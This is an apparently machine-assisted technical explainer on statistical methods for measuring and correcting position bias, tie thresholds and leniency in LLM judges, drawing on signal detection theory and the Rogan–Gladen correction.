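Suppose the judge with a b of 4 compares models X and Y on many prompts. It mildly prefers X's answer on 80% of the prompts (Δ = 1) and strongly prefers Y's on the other 20% (Δ = −3). Without position bias, X would win 59% of the comparisons.

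| Method, all prompts pooled | X's share of wins |
|---|---|
| Position removed from each pair | 59% |
| Probabilities averaged | 49% |
| Flips discarded | 39% |
| Log-odds averaged, from pooled win rates | 44% |

The last three methods all give the wrong winner. Averaging nearly eliminates the mild preferences, reducing X's share on those prompts from 73% to 52%, but weakens the strong ones less. Discarding flips keeps 27% of the prompts where the judge strongly prefers Y and only 5% of the others, so the strong preferences outweigh the mild ones in the remaining data.

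The last row is more surprising, since averaging log-odds worked perfectly on a single pair. Over all prompts, X wins 94.1% of the time when first and 3.8% when second. Half the sum of those two log-odds gives a Δ of −0.23 instead of the average of +0.2, and half their difference gives a b of 3.0 instead of 4. Fitting one Δ and one b to all the verdicts gives the same wrong numbers. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. In a logistic model, averaging over one influence changes the apparent size of the others.

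The solution is to remove the effect of position from each pair before combining pairs. A researcher with the judge's probabilities can average each pair's log-odds over the two orders, convert each result back into a share and average the shares, which gives 59% here. A single verdict in each order gives too little information about any one Δ to do this, so the researcher then needs a model of how Δ varies between prompts. The position term is easier to recover, because the odds among flips are e^(2b) for easy and hard pairs alike.

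The same problem arises in studies of human perception, where researchers often fit a single curve to data pooled over both orders. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana argue that order effects make such pooled data uninterpretable.

### Fitting a position term

In *DIAL*, Cai and colleagues fit the log-odds model to the original verdicts without averaging them. Δ is the difference between two models' scores, and each judge has one position term b. They choose the scores and position terms that make the observed verdicts most probable.

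It can separate b from the scores only if the comparisons link all the models, directly or through others, and include a loop with a nonzero total. A loop is a chain of comparisons that returns to its starting model. Its total is the sum of its steps, where a step counts as +1 if the model being left was shown first and −1 if it was shown second. The score differences cancel around the loop, as in the earlier ring of three answers, so a nonzero total determines b. A pair shown in both orders is the shortest such loop, with a total of 2.

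In one common design that fails this test, a developer compares several new models with several older ones and always shows the new model first. Every loop alternates between new and old models, so its total is zero. Adding a constant to every new model's score and subtracting it from b leaves all the predictions unchanged, so more data of the same kind won't identify b. Showing even one pair in both orders would make b identifiable, though a precise estimate would take many more verdicts.

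Cai and colleagues also prove that order-averaged probabilities generally don't fit a Bradley–Terry model. For example, suppose three models have scores of 6, 3 and 0, and the judge has a b of 4. After averaging, the top model beats the middle one with log-odds of 0.55, and the middle one beats the bottom one by the same amount. A Bradley–Terry model would then give the top model log-odds of 1.10 against the bottom one, but averaging gives 2.76. The mismatch is small when b is small or all the scores are close, because averaging then shrinks every difference by about the same factor.

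The 410,000 judgments come from three datasets. Judges with larger position terms tended to change their choices more often when the order was swapped. The researchers took the five judges most sensitive to order and deleted 95% of the swapped comparisons. They also added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time, regardless of its content. A fit that ignored both order and the judges' identities became much worse at predicting human choices when most of the swaps were missing. Adding the artificial judges also worsened the results of a version of *DIAL* without position terms, while the full version remained stable. The main analysis left out ties, which made up about 7% of the judgments, but counting them as half wins gave similar conclusions.

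Fitted scores also need error bars that account for the tendency of verdicts on the same prompt to share errors. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 83–84% of the time when the calculation treated verdicts as independent, but 94–95% of the time when it grouped them by prompt. Even with grouping, intervals from a model that left out the biases contained the true value only 36% of the time in the largest samples, because more data made them narrower around the wrong value.

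Position is an unusually easy bias to estimate because the same answer can appear in either slot, whereas an answer's length normally stays fixed. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that if every answer has its own score, comparisons alone cannot separate quality from a preference for length. Raising the scores of long answers and lowering the length coefficient to match leaves every prediction unchanged. On 48 sets of real judgments, the data gave no information about how much to attribute to quality and how much to length, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The paper's estimates of length preference therefore depend on assuming that quality and length are unrelated. Showing the judge the same content at two lengths removes the need for that assumption.

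### When one position term is not enough

*DIAL* assumes each judge has one b for all pairs, but real judges often violate this assumption. In Żatuchin's data, GPT-3.5 judged the same film summaries in two runs on the same day, picking the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

Cai and colleagues simulated position effects that varied randomly from pair to pair. As the standard deviation of this variation rose from 0 to 1, the rank correlation between the estimated and true scores fell from about 0.98 to 0.93. The method still did better than one that ignored order. But the simulated variation averaged zero for each judge and was unrelated to the answers, so this was a mild test.

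Position effects that depend on the answers are harder to handle. Suppose a judge multiplies the quality of the first answer by 1.5 and that of the second by 0.5. If X has a quality of 3 and Y a quality of 2, the log-odds of picking X are 3.5 when it comes first and −1.5 when it comes second, giving a Δ of 1 and a b of 2.5. If the qualities are −2 and −3, Δ is still 1 but b becomes −2.5. This judge favours the first of two good answers and the second of two bad ones, much like the models in *Fragile Preferences*. A model with a single b can't represent this change, but averaging the log-odds for each pair gives the correct Δ in both cases.

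Human judgments of duration show a related effect, in which the curve relating a stimulus to people's choices is steeper in one order than the other. According to *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, the classical remedy is to fit a separate curve for each order.

Averaging log-odds also fails if the two answers in a pair gain different amounts from coming first. If X gains 4 and Y gains 2, the average is Δ + 1, and we can't tell that the extra 1 comes from position, however many verdicts we collect on that pair.

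The table lists what each procedure estimates and where it fails. Counting flips as ties and averaging probabilities share a row because they estimate the same quantity.

| Estimator | Target | Assumes | Cost | What it loses | If b is not constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | Δ + b or Δ − b | No position bias | One verdict per pair | Cannot tell preference from position | The error differs between pairs |
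| Random order | Share of wins under shuffled order | Order unrelated to quality | One verdict per pair | Strength of preference; adds noise | Some preferences shrink more than others |
| Flips as ties, or averaged probabilities | Same share, with less noise | Each order used equally often | Two verdicts per pair, or two sets of probabilities | Strength of preference | Some preferences shrink more than others |
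| Discarding flips, then halving the log-odds | Δ | Independent verdicts and equally difficult pairs | Two verdicts per pair | Most of the data if b is large; favours lopsided pairs | Keeps more of the pairs with weak position effects |
| Averaging log-odds for each pair | Δ for that pair | Coming first helps both answers equally | Probabilities, or many runs in each order | Precision when choices are nearly unanimous | Correct if b varies only between pairs; wrong if the two answers gain unequally |
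| Fitting a position term | Scores and b | One b per judge, and scores that explain the preferences | Some pairs in both orders, or another suitable loop | Differences between prompts, unless modelled | b becomes a rough average, and the scores may absorb the rest |

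## Does letting the judge declare a tie solve the problem?

A forced choice makes a judge name a winner even when it has no preference. If the judge can declare a tie, it must decide how large a difference justifies picking a winner. It will miss real differences if this threshold is too high and continue to choose by position if it is too low.

### Two cut-offs instead of one

A tie option replaces the single cut-off of a forced choice with two. The judge picks the first answer if the evidence for it is above the upper cut-off, picks the second if the evidence is below the lower one, and declares a tie in between. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana describe undecided observers as having the same middle region.

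Rao and Kupper added such a region to the Bradley–Terry model in 1967. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain, they reasoned that some judges' perception isn't sharp enough to pick up small differences. Their model places the cut-offs at equal distances, α, on either side of zero. If we add the position term b, a judge that sees answer A first and answer B second picks

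A with log-odds Δ + b − α, and B with log-odds −Δ − b − α,

and otherwise declares a tie. Each of these log-odds compares one verdict with the other two combined. Half their difference is Δ + b, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, is α. One order is therefore enough to estimate the tie threshold, but separating Δ from b still takes both.

The judge in the next table has no position bias and favours the better answer by a Δ of 2. Only α changes from row to row.

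| α | Picks better answer | Ties | Picks worse answer | Correct when it names a winner | Ties on evenly matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0% | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 22% | 5% | 94% | 46% |
| 2 | 50% | 48% | 2% | 97% | 76% |
| 3 | 27% | 72% | 1% | 98% | 91% |

The judge tells the answers apart equally well in every row. A report that left out the ties would show its accuracy rising from 88% to 98%, and a report that counted ties as failures would show it falling to 27%.

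Davidson's 1970 model makes a tie's probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The odds of one item beating the other stay the same however common ties are, so this judge would be right 88% of the time when it named a winner, whatever its tie rate. Whether ties remove a judge's mistakes therefore depends on which of the two models is used. In both models, ties become more likely as the scores get closer, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) points out. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), if all items meet equally often, Davidson's model ranks them exactly as a league table would with two points for a win and one for a tie. Counting a declared tie as half a win then gives the right order, though not the right distances between scores.

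In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) ask an AI judge to describe how two texts differ, and count any feature it leaves out as "no difference cited". In their model, a bigger difference in a feature makes the judge more likely to mention it, and position affects only which text the judge then favours. In the version of Rao and Kupper's model above, by contrast, a strong position bias also makes ties rarer, because it pushes the evidence out of the middle region.

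### Why order effects can get worse

A tie option can make a judge's verdicts depend on order more often. Suppose a judge has no noise, a position term of 1 and an α of 1.5, so its verdict depends only on whether the total evidence passes a cut-off.

| Preference Δ | Forced choice | Tie allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Order flip | Tie in both orders |
| 0.5 to 1 | Order flip | Winner in one order, tie in the other |
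| 1 to 2.5 | Same winner in both orders | Winner in one order, tie in the other |
| Above 2.5 | Same winner in both orders | Same winner in both orders |

Swapping the order no longer reverses the verdict, because α is larger than b. But it now changes the verdict between a win and a tie for any preference between 0.5 and 2.5, a range twice as wide as the one where order mattered before. Whether the judge becomes more consistent depends on how many pairs fall in the old range and how many fall in the new one.

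*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* tested a tie option on its news summaries. It counted a pair as an order disagreement if swapping the two summaries reversed the verdict or if the judge declared a tie in only one order. When four judges gave an overall preference, the tie option increased order disagreement in six of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, reversals fell from 27% to 13% of pairs, but the judge declared a tie in only one order on another 26%.

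Cut-offs alone can't explain DeepSeek-V3.1's behavior. It almost never declared a tie (one pair in 1,200 with the article first), yet its flip rate in that layout rose from 53% to 70%, and the share of its verdicts going to the first slot rose from 76% to 85%. Adding the word "Equal" to the prompt seems to have changed b itself.

The researchers also tested a tie option together with what they call reflection. The judge first analyses each summary separately for consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, without naming a winner. It then compares the summaries on each criterion, drawing on both analyses. The same analyses are used for both presentation orders, so they can't depend on which summary appears first.

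Together, the tie option and reflection cut order disagreement by 44–65% compared with judging each criterion without either. For GPT-4o-mini with the article last, disagreement was 82% with neither, 61% with the tie option alone, 63% with reflection alone and 36% with both.

Most of that consistency comes from ties. With both reflection and a tie option, the judges tied in both orders on 51–67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both orders on only 9–29%. With reflection but no tie option, they named the same winner in both orders on 37–73%. GPT-4o-mini's preferences still depended heavily on position. When it named a winner in both orders, it picked the same position both times in 42–51% of cases, down from 74–82% with neither change.

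The choice of baseline also makes the improvement look larger. The baseline, a forced choice on each criterion, produced more order disagreement than a forced overall preference in seven of the eight settings. Compared with the forced overall preference, the combined method reduced disagreement by 21–66% in seven settings and increased it from 28% to 36% in the eighth. This comparison is rough because it sets one overall verdict against four separate ones.

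### False preferences and missed differences

Nobody labelled those summaries for quality, so the study can't show whether the ties were correct. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) built quality differences into the answers they used. Dark current is the current a light sensor produces in complete darkness, and they use the term for a judge's tendency to name a winner between two identical answers.

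Three open-weight judges that were allowed to declare a tie declared one on all 40 pairs of identical texts. But Llama 3.1 8B named a winner on all 80 pairs of empty or whitespace-only answers. An earlier version of the paper pooled the two kinds of pair and reported a false preference rate of 67%, which made a problem with blank inputs look like a general one.

Usami and colleagues then wrote ten tasks, each with five required elements, and compared answers that met the same requirements in different words. A judge that follows the checklist should declare all 60 pairs ties.

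| Judge | Same answer wins in both orders | Same slot wins in both orders | Winner in one order only | Tie in both orders | Share of verdicts naming a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 0.992 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 0.258 |

Llama declared a tie on every identical pair but never on the reworded ones. It nearly always chose between those by slot, so the tie option didn't correct its bias. As with the self-comparisons in *The Format is the Filter*, a clean result on identical texts didn't predict how the judge would treat different ones.

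Llama and Qwen2.5-14B have almost the same overall rate of false preferences, but they need different remedies. Averaging over both answer orders would cancel nearly all of Llama's false preferences. It would not remove Qwen2.5-14B's 27 consistent choices, because in those cases the model picks the same answer in either order. Some of those choices may be reasonable preferences for better wording, which the checklist doesn't cover.

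The researchers also tried a stricter prompt with Qwen2.5-32B. The share of verdicts naming a winner between equally good answers fell from 0.258 to 0. But when one answer met exactly one more requirement than the other, the share of verdicts picking the better answer fell from 0.940 to 0.500, and the judge declared ties in the cases it missed.

Wider cut-offs alone would produce this pattern, but so would wider cut-offs combined with a loss of ability, and the data can't rule that out. Ignoring position, in Rao and Kupper's model, Δ for the one-requirement gap is about 4.7 under the original prompt. Under the strict prompt, half the verdicts were correct, so Δ must equal α. We know only that α was large enough to produce no false preferences across only ten tasks. If each task counts as one independent observation, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, and so with a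 Δ as low as 1.9.

Usami and colleagues say that showing that ability is unchanged would require an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is smaller than a limit fixed in advance. Failing to find a difference isn't enough. In the earlier version of their paper, they claimed that the criterion had moved without any loss of resolution, but they withdrew that claim in the latest version.

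A larger test used 102 pairs from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark in which the better answers are labelled. The neutral prompt told the judge to declare a tie if the answers were "substantially equivalent", while the strict prompt let it pick a winner only if one answer had a material advantage. The last two columns of this table show the results of applying Rao and Kupper's model to the published counts.

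| Judge and prompt | Better answer | Tie | Worse answer | Δ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 1.56 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1.41 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | 1.99 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 1.59 | 0.24 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, nearly all of the change is in the cut-offs. Qwen3.6-35B picked the worse answer more often under the strict prompt. Wider cut-offs can't cause that, so its Δ fell too, though the drop is small enough that chance could explain it. These estimates pool easy and hard pairs and both orders. Pooling the orders matters for Qwen2.5-32B, which succeeded 46% of the time in one order and 72% in the other under the strict prompt, compared with 87% and 78% under the neutral prompt. Usami and colleagues decline to infer a threshold shift from these counts.

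A strict prompt can also reduce a judge's agreement with the labels mainly on one kind of question. On 485 further pairs, 86% of Qwen3.5-35B's verdicts matched the benchmark's labels with the neutral prompt, and 80% did with the strict one. On questions that test precise instruction following, agreement fell from 59% to 38%.

Ties worked very well on a simpler task. The researchers wrote 96 small programming problems, each with two different-looking correct programs and one faulty one, and checked every program on every allowed input. Three newer judges declared a tie on all 96 pairs of correct programs, in both orders and with either prompt. They still nearly always preferred a correct program to a faulty one. gpt-oss-120b did so 100% of the time and Qwen3.8 did so 95–96% of the time. In this test "equally good" had an exact meaning, and the prompt told the judges to ignore style, length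 and efficiency.

### When a tie hides a real difference

Ties are harder to get right when one answer is only somewhat better. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied a bias towards answers that display citations, such as source titles and sentence numbers. On HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, GPT-5.5 picked the cited answer 86% of the time when the two answers were otherwise identical.

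They then built two sets of 100 HotpotQA pairs in which both answers were correct but the uncited one was better explained. In the "soft" set, the uncited answer was slightly more specific, and two human annotators both preferred it on only one pair. In the "moderate" set, the cited answer left out a necessary step, and both annotators preferred the uncited answer on 91 pairs.

Each judge received five prompts of increasing strictness. When the prompt had no warning, GPT-5.5 picked the cited answer 50.5% of the time on the soft set, DeepSeek V4-Flash 24.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 10%. Every stricter prompt cut all three rates to zero. Most verdicts became ties, in line with the human annotations, where at least one annotator declared a tie on 96% of the soft pairs.

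The moderate set shows what the stricter prompts cost. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that picked the better answer.

| Judge | No warning | Mild warning | Ignore citation format | Correctness first | Tie if final answers match | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 2 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 97.5 | 91 | 71.5 | 11 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 79 | 15 | 97 |
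| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 90 | 25.5 | 98.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 | 99.5 | 97 | 43 | 52 | 96.5 |

Nearly all the lost verdicts became ties. The collapse under the strictest prompt isn't surprising, because judges were told to declare a tie when both answers reached the same correct conclusion, even if one explained it better. Zhao and colleagues treat that prompt as a stress test. The "correctness first" results are more worrying, because that prompt explicitly let judges break a tie in favor of the better-supported answer. Claude still declared a tie in at least one presentation order for 42 of the 100 pairs, and human annotators had judged only five of those 42 to be ties.

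The mild warning told judges not to prefer an answer merely because it appeared to cite sources. This warning alone reduced the cited answer's wins to zero on the soft set, and it lowered the three commercial judges' scores by at most 3 points on the moderate set. The stronger prompts produced more ties on these pairs without further reducing bias.

Besides widening the cut-offs, these prompts may have lowered Δ, because an instruction to disregard how an answer presents its evidence could also lead a judge to disregard the evidence itself. The results on the moderate set can't distinguish these two effects, because the worse answer almost never won under any prompt. Widening alone doesn't explain Gemma's results, since Gemma declared fewer ties under the strictest prompt than under the one before it.

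The two-step method recovered the lost differences. A model first turns both answers into records with fixed fields for the conclusion, supporting facts, reasoning and any missing support, leaving out the citations. The judge then compares only the records. This brought all five judges back to between 96.5% and 100%, and the worse answer never won.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from hiding the citations. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, listing missing support in the record is already part of the judging. The method also costs five to six times as much as a single call, or about $19–22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. It makes sense for a developer to try the mild warning first.

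### Is a neutral answer better evidence of indifference than a flip?

The argument about indifference began with *Utility Engineering*, which made models choose between outcomes with no neutral option. One of its best-known results was that GPT-4o seemed to value human lives differently depending on the country. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked whether the forced choice had created these differences.

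In one experiment, GPT-4o compared saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, for every pairing of 11 countries, in both orders and three times over. With a four-point scale that had no midpoint, some countries scored higher than others. With a five-point scale that included "No preference", GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time, so every country scored exactly 0.50.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent ranking depends on how researchers ask the question. This is a strong objection to reading the forced choices as deeply held values, but it doesn't show that the underlying preference is zero. A judge with a Δ of 1 and an α of 7 would choose the neutral answer more than 99% of the time when it is allowed, but would pick its favoured option 73% of the time when forced to choose. Position alone is also unlikely to explain the ranking, because each country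 appeared equally often in each slot.

In the noise-free model, a flip shows that the preference is smaller than the position term. A tie in both orders shows that the preference and the position term together are smaller than α. Either result limits how strong the preference can be, but doesn't show that it is zero. If α is large, a tie can hide a stronger preference than a flip can.

A tie is still better evidence than a flipped verdict in one respect, because a judge that simply favours a slot would never declare one. Ties also track the content more closely. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, pairs of summaries that a judge tied in both orders were 0.38 standard deviations more similar in meaning than pairs on which it named a winner in both orders. Pairs with flipped verdicts were only 0.11 standard deviations more similar than pairs with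 consistent ones. The size of the gap varied between judges.

The drawback is that α depends on the settings as well as the judge. In the same study, GPT-OSS-120b declared a tie in 12.7% of verdicts at low reasoning effort, 5.8% at medium and 2.3% at high, on identical pairs. Each figure comes from one run, but a threshold that shifts this easily is a poor measure of how strong a preference the judge ignored when it declared a tie.

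GPT-4o's neutral answers could also come from a learned rule against ranking lives by nationality, applied without weighing the two options. Comparing unequal numbers of lives would help to test this. Khan and colleagues only compared one life with one life, whereas *Utility Engineering* derived its exchange rates from comparisons of different numbers of lives. If GPT-4o valued all lives equally and had narrow cut-offs, it should choose ten lives in one country over five in another, whichever the countries. If it still answered "No preference", its neutral answers to the original question would not be evidence that it values the lives equally.

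## How is leniency measured and corrected when answers are judged one at a time?

A judge that grades one answer at a time cannot favour an answer for its position, so its response bias is leniency or strictness. The criterion c measures this bias when trusted labels are available. Many AI judges are lenient, which distorts the pass rates they report.

### Does a plausible explanation fool judges or soften them?

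The image-question test by Cai and colleagues, described in the first section, also makes it possible to work out how much of the damage done by plausible explanations came from leniency. They start from the shares of wrong and right answers that a judge rejects, CRR and IRR, and define

d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR) and c = ½[z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

CRR is 1 − F and IRR is 1 − H, so these are the same d′ and c as before. The sign convention for c varies between papers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to AI overseers, a negative c means a tendency to reject.

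The study tested three explanations: reasoning that a model wrote with its answer, a justification it wrote afterwards, and arguments built with 41 persuasion techniques. These explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 13.8, 12.7 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively. The average c fell by 0.45, 0.39 and 0.39, while the average d′ rose by less than 0.1 in each case, well within the margin of error.

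We can use the average rates for the first kind to separate the effect of the criterion shift from that of lost discrimination. Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers. The observed shift in criterion, with d′ unchanged, would have cut that to about 27%. With them, the actual figure was 28.6%, so the shift towards acceptance accounts for all of the harm on average. Even if d′ had fallen by 0.10, the largest fall in its confidence interval, lost discrimination would have added less than two percentage points to the harm.

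Individual judges differ, as the table shows for the same kind of explanation.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | With reasoning | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% | 12.5% | −1.04 | +0.25 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 40.6% | 32.3% | −0.55 | +0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.1% | 28.1% | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 63.5% | +0.12 | −0.13 |
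| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 34.4% | +0.07 | +0.22 |

For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the criterion explains about 8 of the 13 points, and lower discriminability explains the other 5. But with only 180 answers per judge, a change in d′ of that size could be due to chance. The open-weight judges lost the most, about 20 points on average.

A fall in c could mean that the judge requires less evidence, or that the explanation adds the same amount of apparent evidence to right and wrong answers, which shifts both bell curves up relative to a fixed criterion. The two produce identical verdicts, but the control conditions favour the second reading. Generic filler text made judges slightly stricter (c rose by 0.08), and an explanation borrowed from a different question made all 14 judges much stricter (+0.95 on average). So an explanation makes judges more lenient only if it supports the answer being judged.

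Across the 41 techniques, however, the amount of persuasive rhetoric did not correlate with the damage. Knowing the answer does not fully protect judges either. On 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

### Judges that pass too much

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a more extreme leniency, which they call agreeableness bias. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge all of it. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

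A judge exactly at those two levels has a d′ of 1.08 and a c of −1.21. It can tell valid from invalid feedback to some extent, but it accepts most feedback of both kinds. Gemini 2.5 Pro has about the same ability, with a d′ of 1.07, and a stricter criterion, with a c of −0.45. It looks much better on invalid feedback alone, where it rejected 53.5%, the most of any judge, but it also accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the least of any judge.

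Accuracy hides the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. On this mix, the judge with a d′ of 1.08 would be right 91% of the time, while a rule that accepts everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

Jain and colleagues combined the verdicts of 14 judges. With a majority vote, the estimated share of valid feedback was off by up to 4.8 percentage points. Letting any four judges veto an item reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. The veto makes the panel as a whole stricter, but choosing the threshold of four required human labels.

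In *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues sorted the errors of judges that evaluate computer-using agents and also found mostly leniency. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task, which made up two-thirds of all errors. The judges seem to rely on the agent's own account. Removing the record of its thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while showing the judge different screenshots changed 5–7%, no more than rerunning the same input at a moderate temperature. But the account is also informative, since removing it lowered accuracy by 7 points.

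Leniency is common, but some judges are too strict. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that AI graders tended to score essays lower than human raters did, mostly by a constant amount. A developer therefore has to measure leniency for each judge and task.

### Several thresholds on one scale

When a judge gives grades, each boundary between them is a separate criterion. To find where the criteria lie, we count the answers that reach each grade or better, separately for good and bad answers. Here is an invented judge whose top two thresholds match judges A and B from the first section:

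| Grade at least | Good answers | Bad answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 70% | 1.53 | −1.29 |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| 4 | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | +0.51 |

Each row gives one point on the judge's ROC curve. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.83, a little under the true 0.86, because the lines run below a curve that bows outwards. We can also use the rows to check the assumption of equal widths. If we plot z(H) against z(F), the points should fall on a straight line whose slope is the width of the bad curve divided by the width of the good one. Here the slope is 1, as equal widths require. With any other slope, d′ changes from row to row, and the area under the ROC curve is a better summary.

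The image judges used a four-point scale, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". From their average verdicts on wrong answers, we can place the scale's three thresholds relative to the centre of the wrong-answer curve. A justification written after the answer lowered these thresholds by 0.27, 0.34 and 0.23 standard deviations. The judges therefore became more lenient across the whole scale, including at the boundary for a confident rejection.

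Thresholds can also shift for reasons other than leniency. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) studies raters that avoid the ends of a clinical scale, which means their lowest threshold is too low and their highest is too high. These errors can cancel out in the average score but still hide the extreme cases that matter most in screening.

If thresholds are the only problem, a judge should rank answers well even when its grades are wrong. Sun and colleagues conclude that this is true of their judges, which also graded how efficiently and faithfully agents had completed tasks. GPT-5.5's area under the curve was 66.7%, and its balanced accuracy, the average share of each grade it got right, was 63.5%. This gap is weak evidence of bad thresholds, because the area is usually higher even when thresholds are perfect. For example, our judge with a d′ of 1.53 has an area of 86% but can't exceed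 78% balanced accuracy wherever it puts its criterion. The judges also gave almost every run the top rating for faithfulness, which is better evidence of bad thresholds.

### Why the average score doesn't isolate leniency

Subtracting each judge's average score from its grades doesn't correct for leniency when the judges saw different answers, because the average also depends on how good those answers were. Suppose two identical graders give good answers 4 points and bad ones 2. The first gets a batch with 80% good answers and averages 3.6, while the second gets 20% good answers and averages 2.4. After the subtraction, a good answer scores +0.4 from the first grader and +1.6 from the second, even though both grade the same way.

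*Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had 12 AI agents grade each other and measured each agent's generosity by the average score it gave to the others. Agents with higher scores from their peers were less generous (a correlation of −0.69). This correlation alone can't show that better agents are stricter, because no agent grades its own work, so the best agent grades a slightly weaker set than anyone else. Even twelve equally lenient judges would show a perfect negative correlation for this reason, although the differences in generosity would be only one-eleventh as large as the differences in peer scores.

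If there are trusted labels, leniency can be measured by comparing the judge's scores with the labels on the same answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines it as the judge's total minus the correct total. A judge with a small offset can still make large errors. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges scored answers higher than the human experts did on average. Grok 4.3 had the smallest offset of the four, about 2%, because its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled, but its typical error was the largest of all five, at 13 percentage points.

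The offset also depends on the share of answers that are good. Judge A, with H = 0.90 and F = 0.40, passes 65% of a batch in which half the answers are good, so it looks lenient. With the same criterion, it passes exactly 80% of a batch in which 80% are good, so it looks unbiased, and it looks strict when the share is higher.

### From the observed pass rate to the true one

That dependence can be put to use. Let θ be the true share of good answers. The judge passes a share H of the good ones and a share F of the bad ones, so its observed pass rate is

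p = θH + (1 − θ)F

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − F)/(H − F)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If judge A passes 65% of a model's answers, the true pass rate is (0.65 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 50%.

The denominator H − F, known as Youden's J, is also the fraction of a true difference in pass rates that appears in the raw pass rates. If one model's true pass rate is 10 points higher than another's, the raw gap will be 5 points with judge A and about 2 points with the typical feedback judge in the study by Jain and colleagues, whose H − F is about 0.21.

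Stretching the gap back out also stretches the noise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance of the corrected estimate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + θ²H(1 − H)/m₁] / (H − F)²

where n is the number of answers that only the judge has seen, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers with trusted labels. The table applies it to a true pass rate of 50%, with 1,000 AI verdicts and 100 labels of each kind.

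| H | F | H − F | Observed pass rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 50% | ±5 points |
| 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 65% | ±13 points |
| 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 80% | ±30 points |
| 90% | 80% | 0.10 | 85% | ±54 points |

In the last row, the interval covers every possible pass rate. Collecting more AI verdicts barely helps. Even an unlimited number would shrink judge A's margin only from 13 points to 11, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels used to estimate H and F.

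The correction worked on human votes from Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, it nearly eliminated the bias in the estimated win rates of six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95–99% of the time. The same paper also compares the correction with using the human labels to estimate the pass rate directly. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it has to be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

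Small samples can produce impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating one of the error rates on a film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring AI agents that handled customers' transactions caught about a fifth of the known defects. In one batch it flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula then gives a defect rate of zero or less because there are no flags to scale up. Nobody had measured how often this judge raised false alarms, so its low catch rate could reflect leniency or an inability to detect the defects.

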